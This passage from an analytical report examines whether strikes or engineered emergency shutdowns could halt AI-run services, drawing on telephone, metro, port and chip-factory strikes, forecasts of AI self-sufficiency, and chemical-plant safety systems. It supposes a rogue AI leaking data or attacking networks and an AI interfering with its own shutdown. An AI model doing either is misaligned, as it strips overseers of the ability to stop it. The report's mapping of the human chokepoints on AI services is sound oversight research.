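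The strikers disagreed about whether they had won. Their state leader, Morton Bahr, admitted that the extra money was "anything but impressive" but thought it significant that they had broken AT&T's policy of holding every Bell company to one national pattern. NYU Libraries' *Communications Workers of America, District 1 Records* credits the settlement with preparing the way for national bargaining in 1974. A former striker wrote in Dissent's *Work & Technology in Telephone*, "We lost the strike", and described how the workers had lost skills, jobs and strength to new technology over the following decade.

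### What carries over to a network run by AI

None of these strikes involved AI, but the formula should still apply wherever one unit of service does not delay another. AI would probably reduce the loss both by lowering *h*, because it can answer many enquiries that used to need an operator, and by raising *r*, because employers can use it to cover for absent staff. It is also good at clerical work, so a strike like the one in 1983 would now put less pressure on a company with a lot of paperwork to finish by a deadline.

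Repair and installation are harder to automate. A day after nearly 40,000 Verizon workers went on strike in 2016, the company told Fortune (2016) that its networks were running well, but it was already putting repairs ahead of new connections. Until machines can do this work, workers will keep some leverage, though it takes effect slowly. It may win them a contract, but it is not much use to anyone who needs to stop a harmful network immediately. The evidence from 1968 suggests that telephone workers lost the power to do that before most of them lost their jobs.

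A walkout could be more disruptive than the formula predicts if the supervisors of an AI-run network have never done its work by hand, or if there are far fewer of them than AT&T's 250,000. Telephone managers were good replacements partly because so many had come up through the ranks. During a 1989 strike in California, a Pacific Bell spokeswoman told the Los Angeles Times that "a lot of managers did these jobs before they became managers" (*Pacific Bell Strike Delays Telephone Services in OC*).

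Old telephone exchanges and AI systems also fail differently. A faulty switch in an old exchange usually disrupted only the calls that passed through it. If one AI system manages traffic across a whole network, a single bad decision could affect every call, and the people who would normally catch it might be on strike. The share of calls that need a person on an ordinary day would then be a poor guide to what a strike could stop. The share of work that needs a person is an equally poor guide for services with a bottleneck step, including some automated transport.

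## Paris 2019 and Rotterdam 2025: strikes on automated transport

In December 2019 a strike closed most of the Paris metro, but two driverless lines kept running. In October 2025 a strike by about 700 dockworkers in Rotterdam stopped the loading and unloading of container ships at some of Europe's most automated terminals. Machines did much of the work in both places, but the Rotterdam terminals still needed dockworkers to get containers off ships.

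### Paris: two lines kept running

The Paris strike began on 5 December against a government plan to merge France's 42 pension schemes into one. All the unions at RATP, the public company that runs the metro, called on their members to strike. Drivers had to declare two days ahead whether they would strike, so RATP could plan for the first day. RATP's *Mouvement social* (2019) forecast that eleven of the sixteen lines would close and that three more would run a third or a quarter of their trains, at rush hour only. The driverless lines, 1 and 14, would run normally but might be overcrowded.

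DW's *France strikes as Macron pushes ahead with pension reforms* (2019) reported fourteen closed lines on 9 December, a count that probably includes the three rush-hour lines. On Christmas Day, too, only two lines ran, according to DW's *France* (2019).

The strike faded after seven weeks because many strikers could no longer manage without pay. The Local's *How Paris transport has been hit by return of strikes on Friday* reported that the driverless lines 1 and 14 had run as normal throughout. However, RATP shut one of them on 23 December after a few dozen union activists stopped passengers from boarding near the Gare de Lyon, as PBS News' *Protesters block Paris subway on 19th day of pension strikes* (2019) recounts. Drivers could not halt that line by staying at home, so the activists blocked it in person.

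It is hard to tell how much the two lines weakened the strike. On the morning of 9 December, traffic jams around Paris totalled more than 600 kilometres, about twice the normal level, so the strikers still had plenty of leverage through the other fourteen lines. The government made some concessions on early retirement but kept to its timetable for the bill.

### Who still has to come to work

On line 14, which opened in 1998, a computer system run from a single control room starts, spaces and stops the trains. Platform-edge doors at each station keep people off the track. They open and close with the train doors, and both sets close on time even when passengers are still running to board.

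In *Les vertus silencieuses du management de la ligne 14*, Dunant (2008), the line's director at the time, counted about 290 staff for some 450,000 passengers a day. Some helped passengers in the stations, and others maintained the trains or repaired escalators and leaks. Up to three supervisors at a time ran the control room. If a train broke down, the nearest supervisor hurried through the tunnel to drive it by hand, so supervisors were nicknamed *galopeurs*, or gallopers. *La mise en service de Meteor* (Joseph, Thiéry and colleagues, 2002) describes how the control room combined train control, maintenance and station management. Staff there could see passengers on camera, talk to them by intercom and send someone to help.

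Dunant explained that on a line with drivers, service falls in proportion to the number on strike, so if half the drivers stay away, half the trains run. On a driverless line, a small team of fixed size can run every train, so a strike has no effect on the trains until that team is incomplete, and then it may stop them all. Line 14 had about 45 supervisors. Covering the control room over a full rota took 20 to 25 of them, because they also spent part of their time leading station staff, so about half could have struck without stopping a train. Even more could have struck for a single day, since three shifts of three need only nine people.

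If nearly all the supervisors struck, the line would have to stop, and Dunant said this had already happened on other automated networks. On this view, automation "only changes the rules of the game", and strikes remain possible. The admission is more believable because Dunant, as a manager, had good reason to present the line as strike-proof.

RATP had also made a strike by supervisors less likely. It recruited many of them from its drivers, promoted them to a supervisory grade and gave them teams to lead. No supervisors struck in 2007, a year of large strikes over pensions. If they had, senior managers could have tried to replace them, though Dunant hoped never to need this and thought relations with staff would take years to recover afterwards. Training newcomers would have taken months. When line 1 went driverless, its newly qualified supervisors had 144 days of training, according to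 Île-de-France Mobilités (2012).

A member of Dunant's audience asked whether a shared control room for all the driverless lines would bring together enough supervisors to stop every line at once. Another said this happened in air traffic control. Dunant agreed that separate control rooms reduce the risk, but said RATP had them mainly for other reasons.

RATP did not say in its statements whether these supervisors joined the Paris strike. It said only that it had concentrated its staff on the most important lines, including 1 and 14. The supervisors may all have worked, as in 2007, or some may have struck while colleagues covered for them, which Dunant's figures suggest would have been easy. Either way, Paris shows what happens when drivers strike and the control room is still staffed, so it is not evidence that a driverless line can run without people.

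The supervisors can also halt the trains from their desks. The same few people could therefore stop this line either by striking or by engineered shutdown, the two methods this report compares.

### Nuremberg and London: driverless trains that stopped

Two of the three subway lines in Nuremberg, Germany, run without drivers. On 11 February 2026 the union Verdi held a 24-hour strike at the city's transport company, VAG, and VAG's *Warning strike* (2026) announced that none of the three lines would run. The trains stayed in their depots again during a strike on 8 April, according to TAG24's *Warnstreiks legen Nahverkehr in Nürnberg und Landshut lahm*.

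VAG did not say whose absence had stopped the driverless lines. It was most likely that of the control-room staff, who monitor the trains and can intervene in an emergency, as Fraunhofer's *Driverless rail vehicles* describes. Munich's subway stopped on the same February day, and wallstreet-online's *Warnstreiks legen Nahverkehr in München und Nürnberg lahm* blamed a shortage of both drivers and control-room staff. But Munich's trains have drivers, so this doesn't settle the question for Nuremberg. VAG may also have decided that it could not safely open the stations. The length of the strike probably mattered too, because it is easier to persuade all the control-room staff to give up one day's pay than seven weeks' pay.

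London's Docklands Light Railway is automated too, but each train carries an attendant. The blogger CLondoner92 writes in *What is GoA?* (2026) that the service cannot legally run if the attendants or the control-room staff walk out, and that strikes suspended it completely in November 2023 and September 2025. The socialist news site WSWS (2025), which sided with the strikers, described the trains standing idle in their sidings during the 2025 strike.

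Maintenance staff can also restrict a service. In November 2025, a strike by maintenance workers limited the operating hours of Montreal's metro, which has drivers, according to Trains' *Strike to disrupt Montreal transit through Nov. 28* (2025).

### Rotterdam: 700 lashers and a queue of ships

Lashers fasten containers to a ship's deck with steel rods and locks, and release them before a crane can lift them. The work is manual and heavy. Containers in the hold sit in vertical guides and need no rods, but a crane cannot reach them until it has cleared the deck above.

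Almost everything around the lashers in Rotterdam had been automated. In *As Robots Muscle In, Rotterdam's Dockworkers Vote to Strike*, Morris (2015) describes a terminal that received its first ship in December 2014, with automated cranes to load and unload ships and automated vehicles to carry containers from the quay towards the trucks and trains. Morris lists "fewer worries about labor disruption" among the attractions of automation.

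At 3:15 p.m. on 8 October 2025, the lashers at International Lashing Services and Matrans, the two contractors that did all the lashing in the port, walked out for 48 hours. Schuler (2025), in *48-Hour Lashing Strike Halts Container Operations at Port of Rotterdam*, reported that the strike affected all the major container terminals, although tugs and harbour pilots were still working. On 10 October the strikers rejected the employers' offers and extended the strike indefinitely. The rates that the terminals paid the contractors largely determined what the lashers could earn, although the terminals did not employ them.

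A port spokesperson said that lashers normally handle 17,000 full import containers a day, according to Maritime Logistics Professional's *Ship Backlog Grows Amidst Lashers' Strike at Rotterdam Port* (2025). The port handled 7 million standard twenty-foot units in the first half of 2025, or about 39,000 a day in both directions, so the 17,000 is probably also in those units. At 17,000 a day, the strike held up nearly 80,000 import containers before it paused on 13 October.

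The usual queue of six or seven ships had grown to thirteen by 9 October, though the port still attributed most of the increase to a storm. The Maritime Executive's *Shipping Backlog Eases with Tentative Settlement in Rotterdam Strike* (2025) reported that 33 vessels were waiting by 13 October, 15 of them deep-sea container ships. Ships would normally have diverted to Antwerp, but harbour pilots there were working to rule. Without a full walkout, they had cut Antwerp's traffic from at least 60 ships a day to 31.

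Work continued on the landward side. In Axxess International's *Freight News* (2025), the terminal operator Hutchison Ports said it was still handling barges, trains and trucks, which need no lashing. The port's oil and dry bulk terminals also ran as usual, according to S&P Global's *Port of Antwerp sees temporary relief from strikes* (2025).

Even so, the port authority declared that "much of society is also grinding to a halt", according to S&P Global. This was an exaggeration, made while the authority was asking a court to limit the strike. It did have a case on food, which fills a quarter of the import containers, according to The Maritime Executive's *Rotterdam Container Ops Remains at Standstill as Lashers Extend Strike* (2025). The lashers themselves made one exception, sending a team to release nine refrigerated containers of fresh fish after the cargo owner pleaded for them, according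 to the International Transport Workers' Federation's *Court intervenes in Rotterdam’s biggest ever lasher strike* (2025). Like the tanker drivers in Northern Ireland, they could serve one customer while the rest waited.

The union argued that the delays were inconvenient but did not do the broad social harm that Dutch law requires before a judge can intervene. The Maritime Executive's *Container Flow Resumes in Rotterdam as Court Orders Strikers Back to Work* reports that the court disagreed. It suspended the strike from 7 a.m. on Monday 13 October until the same time on Friday, while talks continued. (In Nuremberg the following March, a labour court refused to ban a transport strike, partly because the union had agreed to emergency cover.)

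The port expected clearing the backlog to take until the end of October. Although the strike lasted less than five days, the port would have needed about eighteen days to catch up, even working 25% faster than normal.

The two sides reached a tentative agreement on 17 October, the day the strike could have resumed. It gave the lashers 17% to 20% more over three years. The European Transport Workers' Federation's *Rotterdam dockers show the power of unity!* (2025) calls the deal a historic victory, but its figures include automatic compensation for inflation. WageIndicator's *Netherlands* (2025) puts the rise on top of inflation at over 4% a year. The union had asked for 7% and then 6.5%, and the employers had reportedly offered 4%. If those figures are comparable, the lashers won less than the headline figures suggest, despite having shut the port to container ships.

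### Five steps, four of them automated

Suppose every imported container at a terminal goes through five steps, and people do only the first. The numbers here are invented.

| Step | Done by | Containers an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Release the container on the ship | Lashers | 120 |
| Lift it onto the quay | Automated crane | 100 |
| Carry it to the storage yard | Automated vehicle | 130 |
| Stack it | Automated crane | 110 |
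| Load it onto a truck or train | Automated crane | 125 |

No container can skip a step, so over time the terminal handles only as many as its slowest step allows:

throughput = the smallest of 120, 100, 130, 110 and 125 = 100 an hour

If all the lashers strike, the terminal's throughput falls to 0, even though machines do four of the five steps. If replacement staff can do a quarter of the lashing, the terminal handles 30 containers an hour and loses 70% of its normal output. If only one lasher in ten strikes, the others can still release 108 containers an hour, and the terminal loses no output because its cranes can lift only 100.

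Suppose the owner doubles the speed of all four machines. The terminal then handles 120 containers an hour on a normal day, with lashing as the slowest step. Because the owner has sped up everything else, a full strike by the lashers now stops 120 containers an hour instead of 100.

In the formula for telephone strikes, *h* would be 100% here, because every container needs a person at some point.

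The Paris lines that closed had a bottleneck step of this kind, because no train left without a driver. By 2008 all but one of the city's lines with drivers had automatic piloting, which drivers used much of the time so that they could concentrate on passengers getting on and off.

The control room is a bottleneck on a driverless line because every train depends on it. Paris differed from Rotterdam partly in the number of people involved. RATP needed three supervisors at a time and had about 45 on line 14 alone, whereas Rotterdam's terminals needed hundreds of trained lashers, and both firms that supplied them were on strike. A very small crew at a bottleneck is easy to replace if only a few members strike. But it may also be easier to organise, as Nuremberg suggests, and the line stops if the whole crew strikes.

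Storage between the steps delays the effect. If the yard in the example holds 3,000 imported containers when the strike begins, and trucks and trains remove 100 an hour, the landward side can carry on for 30 hours. After that there would be no imports left to collect, and export containers would pile up with no ship to take them. This delay is probably why Hutchison could report normal work on the landward side early in the strike.

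None of these systems was AI in the modern sense, but a strike's effect depends on which steps still need people, whatever kind of machine does the rest. AI would probably change which steps those are. Monitoring trains from a control room is screen work, and AI agents could plausibly take over much of it. That would remove the only group that could have stopped lines 1 and 14 by walking out. Lashing containers is manual work, so it would probably need people for longer.

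A strike at a bottleneck also stops the flow of goods but not the machines. The terminals' computers and vehicles stayed on throughout the Rotterdam strike. If an AI system running a port were doing harm that didn't depend on moving goods, such as leaking data or attacking other networks, the lashers could not stop it by walking out.

### How long a manual step lasts

Lashing has survived decades of automation of the work around it. According to ITF, Rotterdam has more lashers now than in 1991, when they last held a strike this big. The 2025 agreement includes money to train young lashers and make the job more attractive, so neither side seems to expect the job to disappear soon.

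An owner can remove a manual step by building a machine to do it or by redesigning the service so that it isn't needed. Telephone companies redesigned the service when they replaced switchboards, where operators plugged in cords, with automatic exchanges. Engineers have tried both approaches with lashing containers to ships. Machines at some terminals remove the locks from the corners of containers on the quay, and some ships have guides above deck that hold containers without rods. But ships last for decades, and a terminal cannot rebuild the ones that call there. The shipowner would also have to pay for the guides, while much of the benefit of avoiding a strike would go to the port.

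Metro lines are easier to convert because one operator controls the trains, track and stations. Line 4 in Paris was driverless by January 2024, according to RATP (2024), and RATP's *Métro automatique* (2026) lists five fully driverless lines in the city. A drivers' strike like the one in 2019 would now leave more of the network running. Strikes may also speed up automation, because they often give the owner a reason to stop depending on workers who can halt the service. A French Assemblée nationale document records a passengers' association saying that recent strikes had made passengers keener to see more lines automated.

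Unions can bargain over automation in advance, but they do not always bargain to keep their leverage. When Rotterdam's new terminals opened in 2015, the union expected automation to eliminate nearly a fifth of the port's jobs within two years. It demanded nine years without layoffs, and the operators offered four and a half. Such a guarantee protects dockers' income but does not ensure that the port still needs their work, so the union has less labour to withhold each year.

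American dockworkers have gone further and bargained over which machines ports may use. After a three-day strike in October 2024, the International Longshoremen's Association agreed to a six-year contract for ports on the East and Gulf coasts, which its members ratified in February 2025. The contract keeps an earlier ban on fully automated terminals and equipment, which work with no human involvement. Employers may introduce semi-automated cranes but must provide union jobs alongside them.

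The ban probably gives the union more leverage than the promise of jobs does. If a contract only puts a worker beside a crane that can run alone, the employer will be tempted to run it without the worker during a strike. An employer that never bought such a crane cannot do this. But the ban lasts only as long as the contract, and ports elsewhere are free to automate in the meantime.

A safety law can still bind during a strike when a contract may not. Trains on the Docklands Light Railway can drive themselves, so if CLondoner92 is right about the law, the attendants can stop the railway largely because a rule forbids running without them. A government could make it possible to stop an AI-run service in a similar way, by requiring a person at a step that every unit must pass through. But that person's union could then also stop the service over pay, and a later government could repeal the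 rule the first time that happened.

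## If everyone stopped work: how long AI-run services could continue without people

The strikers in Paris and Rotterdam withdrew one kind of work while nearly everyone else carried on. If all human work stopped at once, including that of the managers and soldiers who might otherwise stand in, an AI-run service would continue for as long as it could run unattended and then fail, unless AI systems could do every job it depends on. Nobody has tried this, so the evidence comes from forecasts, engineers' estimates and smaller stoppages.

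### Self-sufficient AI: ten years or fifty

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The population includes its chips, the industry that makes and powers them, and robots to build and repair all of it. An AI that could operate a power station would not qualify if it relied on people for maintenance and had no robots to replace them. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

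Cotra and Lee debate that forecast in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, puts the chance that AI will stop needing humans within the next twenty years below 10%. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra relies mainly on trends in AI software. She told the podcast 80,000 Hours that large models, lots of data and learning by imitation are driving progress in robotics, as they are in other AI. She expects AI in the early 2030s to beat the best human experts at any task a person can do remotely from a computer. Such AI could use human labour to build robots, and within a year or two those robots might be running chip factories, doing repairs and gathering raw materials. Cotra doubts that regulation or habit would delay this by more than a couple of years, because AI companies are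 already automating their own research as aggressively as they can.

Lee cites Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunches at four miles an hour. He went to see them six years before the debate and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though the hardware needed no major breakthrough. He also cites Waymo's driverless cars, which handled 99% of cases correctly a decade ago, when nobody could predict how long the remaining cases would take. Lee expects it to take another ten to twenty years after a humanoid robot works as well as a person before there are hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable ones.

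They disagree about why humanoid robots are not very useful today. Cotra suspects the software is the problem, in which case better AI could quickly make the thousands of robots that factories already produce each year more useful. Lee puts more weight on the limits of robot bodies. Human hands are full of touch sensors, and a human body can work for decades, while a robot is not worth buying if a motor in its elbow wears out after a week. He expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job with specialised machines and hire a person for the rest.

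Lee also points to knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on what those workers know because doing so is profitable, and that a capable enough AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

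Lee's examples are probably better evidence about mines and power lines, where machines must cope with scattered and awkward places, than about chip factories, whose owners are rich and control the whole building. But self-sufficiency requires all of these, so the slowest job to automate sets the date. This favours Lee, unless AI finds a way around the slow jobs. Cotra takes that possibility seriously, and suggests that tiny self-replicating machines might arrive before enough robots do. (Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster whom Rodriguez interviewed, expects superintelligent AI to create a robot economy within months.)

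Cotra writes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that removing all the people from any major sector now would cut its output by 100%. She thinks even AI research would stop within weeks if AI agents had to do it alone, though she would not be very surprised to be wrong.

### What would fail first

An AI model does not wear out, so it could run for as long as its computers did, unless it hit an error that only a person could fix. The computers would probably lose power within days.

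In *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, Una estimates how long North American power plants would run if their staff disappeared within a few hours. Una had spent many months in power-station control rooms, but the estimates are informal and date from a time when coal supplied half of American electricity.

| Power plant | What is likely to stop it | Unattended running time |
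|---|---|---|
| Coal | Coal runs short, or nobody answers an alarm | 12–18 hours for many plants |
| Gas turbine with a steam stage | More controls and moving parts to attend to | 1–2 days |
| Simple gas turbine | The pipeline loses pressure | 1–3 days |
| Nuclear | A fault that requires an operator | A few days to a week |
| Hydroelectric | Equipment breaks | Days or weeks |

Coal plants fail early because someone has to bulldoze coal onto a conveyor, and the bunkers inside hold roughly 8 to 24 hours' supply. An operator also has to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours on average.

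The grid would fail before its most durable plants did, because each plant that shuts down puts more strain on the others. Una expects scattered blackouts after four to six hours and a loss of power across most of the United States and Canada within a day. In August 2003, a cascade of failures shut down more than 265 power plants within a few hours, even though operators were trying to contain it. National Geographic likewise says fossil-fuel plants would run for 24 hours or less without a continuous supply of fuel. Coal's share of generation is much smaller than when Una wrote, and wind and solar farms need no fuel deliveries, so the power might now last somewhat longer. AI could also do some of the control-room work.

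Data centres have their own generators. Microsoft's *Datacenter fuel safety and sustainability fact sheet* (2022) says that its sites store enough fuel for up to 48 hours. If the grid lasts a day, such a site could run for about

24 + 48 = 72 hours, or three days.

A small fault could stop a service sooner. Mission Critical's *Revealing the myth of single person continuous shift coverage* recommends at least two trained people on every shift, who can fix most problems with cooling, generators and fire protection before the computers go down. Keeping two people there around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or between eight and nine full-time jobs. A large data centre therefore depends on people for its power and cooling, though the crew may be very small.

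If an AI company had its own hydroelectric dam and could keep its computers on for months, broken parts would become the problem. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) reports that replacing a large custom-built transformer takes months and sometimes years, even when industry is working normally. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) found little historical precedent for keeping a power source running without modern supply chains, though it calls its review very shallow.

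Closing chip factories would affect AI-run services last, because chips already in data centres would keep working. Output at the factories seems to fall quickly when staff are absent. On 23 April 2026 workers at Samsung, the South Korean company that is the world's largest memory chip maker, rallied before a planned strike. TrendForce's *Samsung’s May Strike Seen Disrupting Up to 4% of DRAM Output* (2026) relays a Korean report that production of chips for other companies fell by 58.1% during that night's shift, while memory production, which is more automated, fell by 18.4%. Restarting and stabilising the automated lines after a long strike could take another two to three weeks.

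AFP's *Union calls strike at South Korea chip giant Samsung Electronics* (2026) later quoted a TrendForce analyst as saying that automation would probably keep memory output at full capacity during the strike. The strike never took place, so the forecast was never tested, but it already looks optimistic given one night's figures. Both the forecast and the figures also concern a factory where most staff would still have come to work.

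A service can also fail long before everyone leaves. According to *Models for managing the impact of an epidemic* (2015), a refinery that lost 30% of its staff would have to shut, and a water-treatment plant needs about 90% of its workers to keep running. Denkenberger and colleagues describe how failures could spread in a severe pandemic. Too few people would be left to repair the grid, and power stations would trip with nobody to restart them. The blackout would cut off telephones, water and fuel extraction, so nobody could deliver the parts the grid needs. Some of these failures would take less than a day, and others days or months.

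While services kept running without people, AI might also build what it lacked. Cotra considers an AI that has the skills to maintain a power grid but too few robots when people disappear. It might struggle, or it might find a creative solution. If it succeeded, it would have met her definition of self-sufficiency, even though people had maintained the grid until they left. She expects a period in which nobody can tell how replaceable the last few workers are, so people planning a walkout during that period would not know whether it could work.

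### Fewer workers, and untrained ones

AI may need far fewer people long before it can do without them altogether. Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions of people. She wants someone to map every step of AI production and track how that number falls, because once it reaches thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough to keep AI running. Lee doubts that it will fall so far. If AI needs a mineral from Chile, someone has to be at that mine, and when a cable fails, someone has to climb the telephone pole. He thinks such jobs would require millions of people or more.

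A drop in the skill AI-run services require may matter sooner than a drop in the number of workers they need. Cotra describes unskilled workers wearing head-mounted cameras, with an AI directing them through earpieces. Lee thinks an AI could run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could affordably do everything people can. He hopes people would not put up with it. They would accept it much more easily as a few weeks of well-paid work during somebody else's strike.

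In Northern Ireland in 1974, 15,000 soldiers could not stand in for a few hundred power-station engineers and technicians. Suppose that 200 technicians strike at a similar service, and their managers can do a tenth of the work. That leaves the work of 180 technicians. If AI instructions let an untrained person do half as much as a technician, the owner needs

180 ÷ 0.5 = 360 recruits.

In this invented example, 360 is a small part of 15,000. The technicians would have lost their leverage even though the service needed more human workers than before. To halt it, they would also have to persuade everyone who might take their jobs to refuse the work.

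An AI's instructions through an earpiece cannot give a recruit a welder's manual skill, and a recruit who cannot tell good instructions from bad ones may damage the plant. The AI also has to know what the technicians know. Wormuth, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Electric Power Grids Under High-Absenteeism Pandemics*, call the loss of institutional knowledge a devastating risk for electricity companies, which would have to spend huge sums to regain it. Workers who want to keep their leverage therefore have a reason to bargain over whether their employer may record how they do their jobs.

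Some employers already aim to run factories without workers. Samsung plans AI-driven factories by 2030, with AI agents to plan maintenance and repairs, and humanoid and specialised robots to operate the lines and move materials. Saleem (2026), in *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage*, presents the plan as a response to the union, but that may not be the main motive. TrendForce reports that Samsung's rival SK hynix also wants autonomous factories by 2030, and that one of its executives says building more factories cannot by itself meet the demand for memory chips.

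### Whether people could organise it, or survive it

Until AI is self-sufficient, AI-run services would eventually stop if everyone stopped working. But there are strong reasons to doubt that people could organise such a stoppage or survive it.

People who stopped all work would lose their own food, power and communications. Denkenberger and colleagues mention that humanity might shut off the world's electricity to stop a rogue AI. They note that researchers have assumed a global loss of electricity would cause mass starvation, because modern farming depends on industry and the world has only a few months of stored food. Cities would suffer much sooner. If the grid failed after a day and the water pumps stopped, taps could run dry while a data centre still had two days of generator fuel.

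Each person also gains by letting others strike. Let *p* be the chance that one more striker decides the outcome, *b* what that person gains if the strike succeeds, and *c* what striking costs them. Somebody who thinks only of their own interests will strike if

p × b > c

If success is worth $50,000 to each worker and striking costs them $5,000, *p* has to be above 10%. One of nine people in a control room might well believe *p* is that high, but one of ten million workers could not. People also strike out of anger or loyalty to one another, so the formula makes strikes look rarer than they are. Still, it suggests that a strike by everyone is about the hardest kind to organise.

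Workers can divide even after winning a deal. In May 2026, more than 48,000 Samsung workers were due to strike for 18 days, but their unions reached a deal hours before the start (Liu and Seo, 2026, *AI turned Samsung into a $1 trillion company*). Samsung agreed to scrap its cap on bonuses and to set aside 10.5% of a measure of profit for bonuses in its chip division. But the deal paid chip workers up to 100 times as much as smartphone staff, and about 18,000 members left the largest union, according to Tech Times' *Samsung First-Ever Majority Union Collapses* (2026). The union lost its majority status in early June, and Fan (2026, *Samsung's biggest union loses majority status after bonus talks*) expected this to weaken it in future talks.

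Some people would keep working anyway, for pay or out of loyalty. Wormuth and colleagues describe a culture among electricity workers in which keeping the lights on comes first. Pandemics give a rough idea of how many people turn up when work is dangerous. *The analysis of factors affecting municipal employees’ willingness to report to work* cites studies in which 20–30% of working people said they would not leave home during an influenza pandemic, which implies that most would leave home. But fear of infection and protest are different reasons for staying away from work, and people do not always do what they say they will in surveys.

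Even a small minority of loyal staff could keep services running longer. Una thinks that if power companies had warning and kept some of their operators, they could split the grid into islands, cut off whole districts and run the remaining plants for much longer. Coal plants had 45 to 60 days' fuel on site, which they could stretch to six months at lower output, and nuclear plants could run for perhaps a year. PBS's *U.S. allowing longer shifts at nuclear plants in pandemic* reports that American nuclear plants considered housing crews on site and bringing back former operators when they feared losing staff to Covid-19. An AI company facing a walkout could do the same, and could afford to pay very well.

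The usual reply is that nobody needs to withdraw all work. In a *targeted stoppage*, a small group halts something that the AI needs and the public can do without for a while. Chip factories and the building sites for new ones are good targets because delays there leave nobody hungry. *South Korea concrete strike clouds chip supply* (Chen, 2026) reports that a strike by South Korean concrete-truck drivers disrupted such building sites in June 2026. Members of a small group also have more reason to think that their own absence matters.

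Shutting down a chosen target can also be difficult. TrendForce's *Samsung Strike Seen Contained on Revenue Impact* (2026) reports a Korean newspaper's view that a full shutdown of Samsung's chip production was highly unlikely, because workers would have had to coordinate across sites, shifts and jobs. Safety law on toxic gases also limited what the strikers could do, and a court had ordered normal staffing at Samsung during any walkout.

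Strike funds, which replace part of the strikers' lost pay, reduce *c*. In the example above, a fund that covered 80% of the $5,000 would lower the necessary *p* from 10% to 2%. Money can also let strikers hold out longer, as unemployment pay did for New York's telephone workers in 1971. But a fund only works while other people are still growing, delivering and selling food. In a total withdrawal, strikers would need food stockpiles, and Denkenberger and colleagues consider storing years of food too expensive.

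The strikes that harm the public least also tend to take the longest to have an effect. A strike at a chip factory would limit how fast AI could grow, but the chips already in use would keep working, perhaps for years. A walkout by technicians at a data centre could stop it much sooner, but so few of them work there that the owner might need only a handful of replacements.

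## Emergency shutdown in chemical plants: how reliable an engineered stop can be

A walkout works only if enough people join and nobody replaces them. A chemical plant's automatic shutdown system needs no one's agreement, and engineers can estimate how often it will fail. A good one may fail about once in two thousand attempts. That estimate holds only under certain conditions, and an AI system that could interfere with its own shutdown would violate the most important one.

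### How the shutdown works

A chemical plant's ordinary control system adjusts pumps, heaters and valves to keep production going. A *safety instrumented system* measures the same process separately and shuts it down if it leaves safe limits. *Concepts and Requirements*, a textbook summary from the Norwegian university NTNU, lists the system's three basic parts: a sensor, a logic solver that interprets the sensor's signal, and a final element, often a valve, that carries out the shutdown.

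Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, give the example of a storage tank. The control system sets how fast the tank fills. If its valve opens by mistake, the tank can overflow, so the tank also has a separate level sensor, logic solver and shutdown valve that do nothing else. In a typical design, an emergency would go like this:

1. The sensor measures the level and sends it to the logic solver.
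2. The logic solver compares the level with a fixed limit.
3. If the level is too high, the logic solver cuts the signal that keeps the shutdown valve open.
4. A spring closes the valve, which stays closed until someone resets it.

Because the valve needs a signal to stay open, a broken wire or a power cut has the same effect as a command to stop. Perez notes that this fail-safe arrangement is common practice, although the industry's technical standard does not require it. But a power cut can also stop a plant that is running safely. A faulty sensor can do the same, so some plants fit three sensors and shut down when any two show danger. One faulty sensor then cannot stop the plant on its own, or prevent the other two from stopping it.

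Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, wants the shutdown system to be independent of the control system. If the two shared a level sensor and it stuck, the control system would overfill the tank, and the shutdown system would get the same false reading and do nothing. HSE also tells plants to treat a control-system failure as a possible cause of an accident, and not to count the control system as protection against one.

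Operators can stop a plant too, usually after an alarm. HSE typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the right action one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, the figure might improve to one in a hundred. An automatic system can be much more reliable. If it also fails, relief valves and physical containment may still limit the damage.

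### Stopping in the right order

A chemical plant needs what Perez calls a sequenced stop. Suppose, for example, that two liquids react in a vessel and give off heat. Cooling water carries the heat away, and a stirrer keeps the temperature even. If someone cuts the power to the whole plant, the cooling pump and the stirrer stop, but the liquids keep reacting. The mixture gets hotter, which makes it react faster and heat up further, and the vessel may burst.

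A safer order would be to close the feed valves, keep cooling and stirring until the reaction dies down, and only then turn off the pumps. If the reaction did not die down, the system could inject a chemical to inhibit it. A spring can close the feed valves without power, but no device that simple can keep cold water flowing. HSE therefore treats the cooling water, the backup electricity and anything else the shutdown relies on as part of the safety system.

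HSE also recommends measuring a danger as directly as possible. For example, a sensor that measures how fast a stirrer's shaft turns will give a normal reading even if the blades have fallen off. Measuring the force needed to turn the shaft would reveal the fault.

### One failure in 230 attempts

Engineers rate a shutdown system by its *probability of failure on demand* (PFD), the average chance that it will not work when the plant needs it. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels, which Iddir, a risk engineer, describes as order-of-magnitude bands of risk reduction. These are the bands for systems that have to act no more than about once a year:

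| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | One failure in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 attempts |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 attempts |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 attempts |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 attempts |

A shutdown valve may stand open for years. If it seizes up, nobody notices until someone tests it or the plant needs it. Let λ be the rate of these hidden dangerous failures, and *T* the time between tests. Just after a successful test, the chance that the system has failed is zero. It rises steadily to about λ*T* just before the next test, so the average is half of that:

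PFD ≈ λT / 2

Suppose that a single chain of sensor, logic solver and valve has a λ of 0.000001 per hour, which is one hidden failure in about 114 years. If staff test it once a year, *T* is 8,760 hours:

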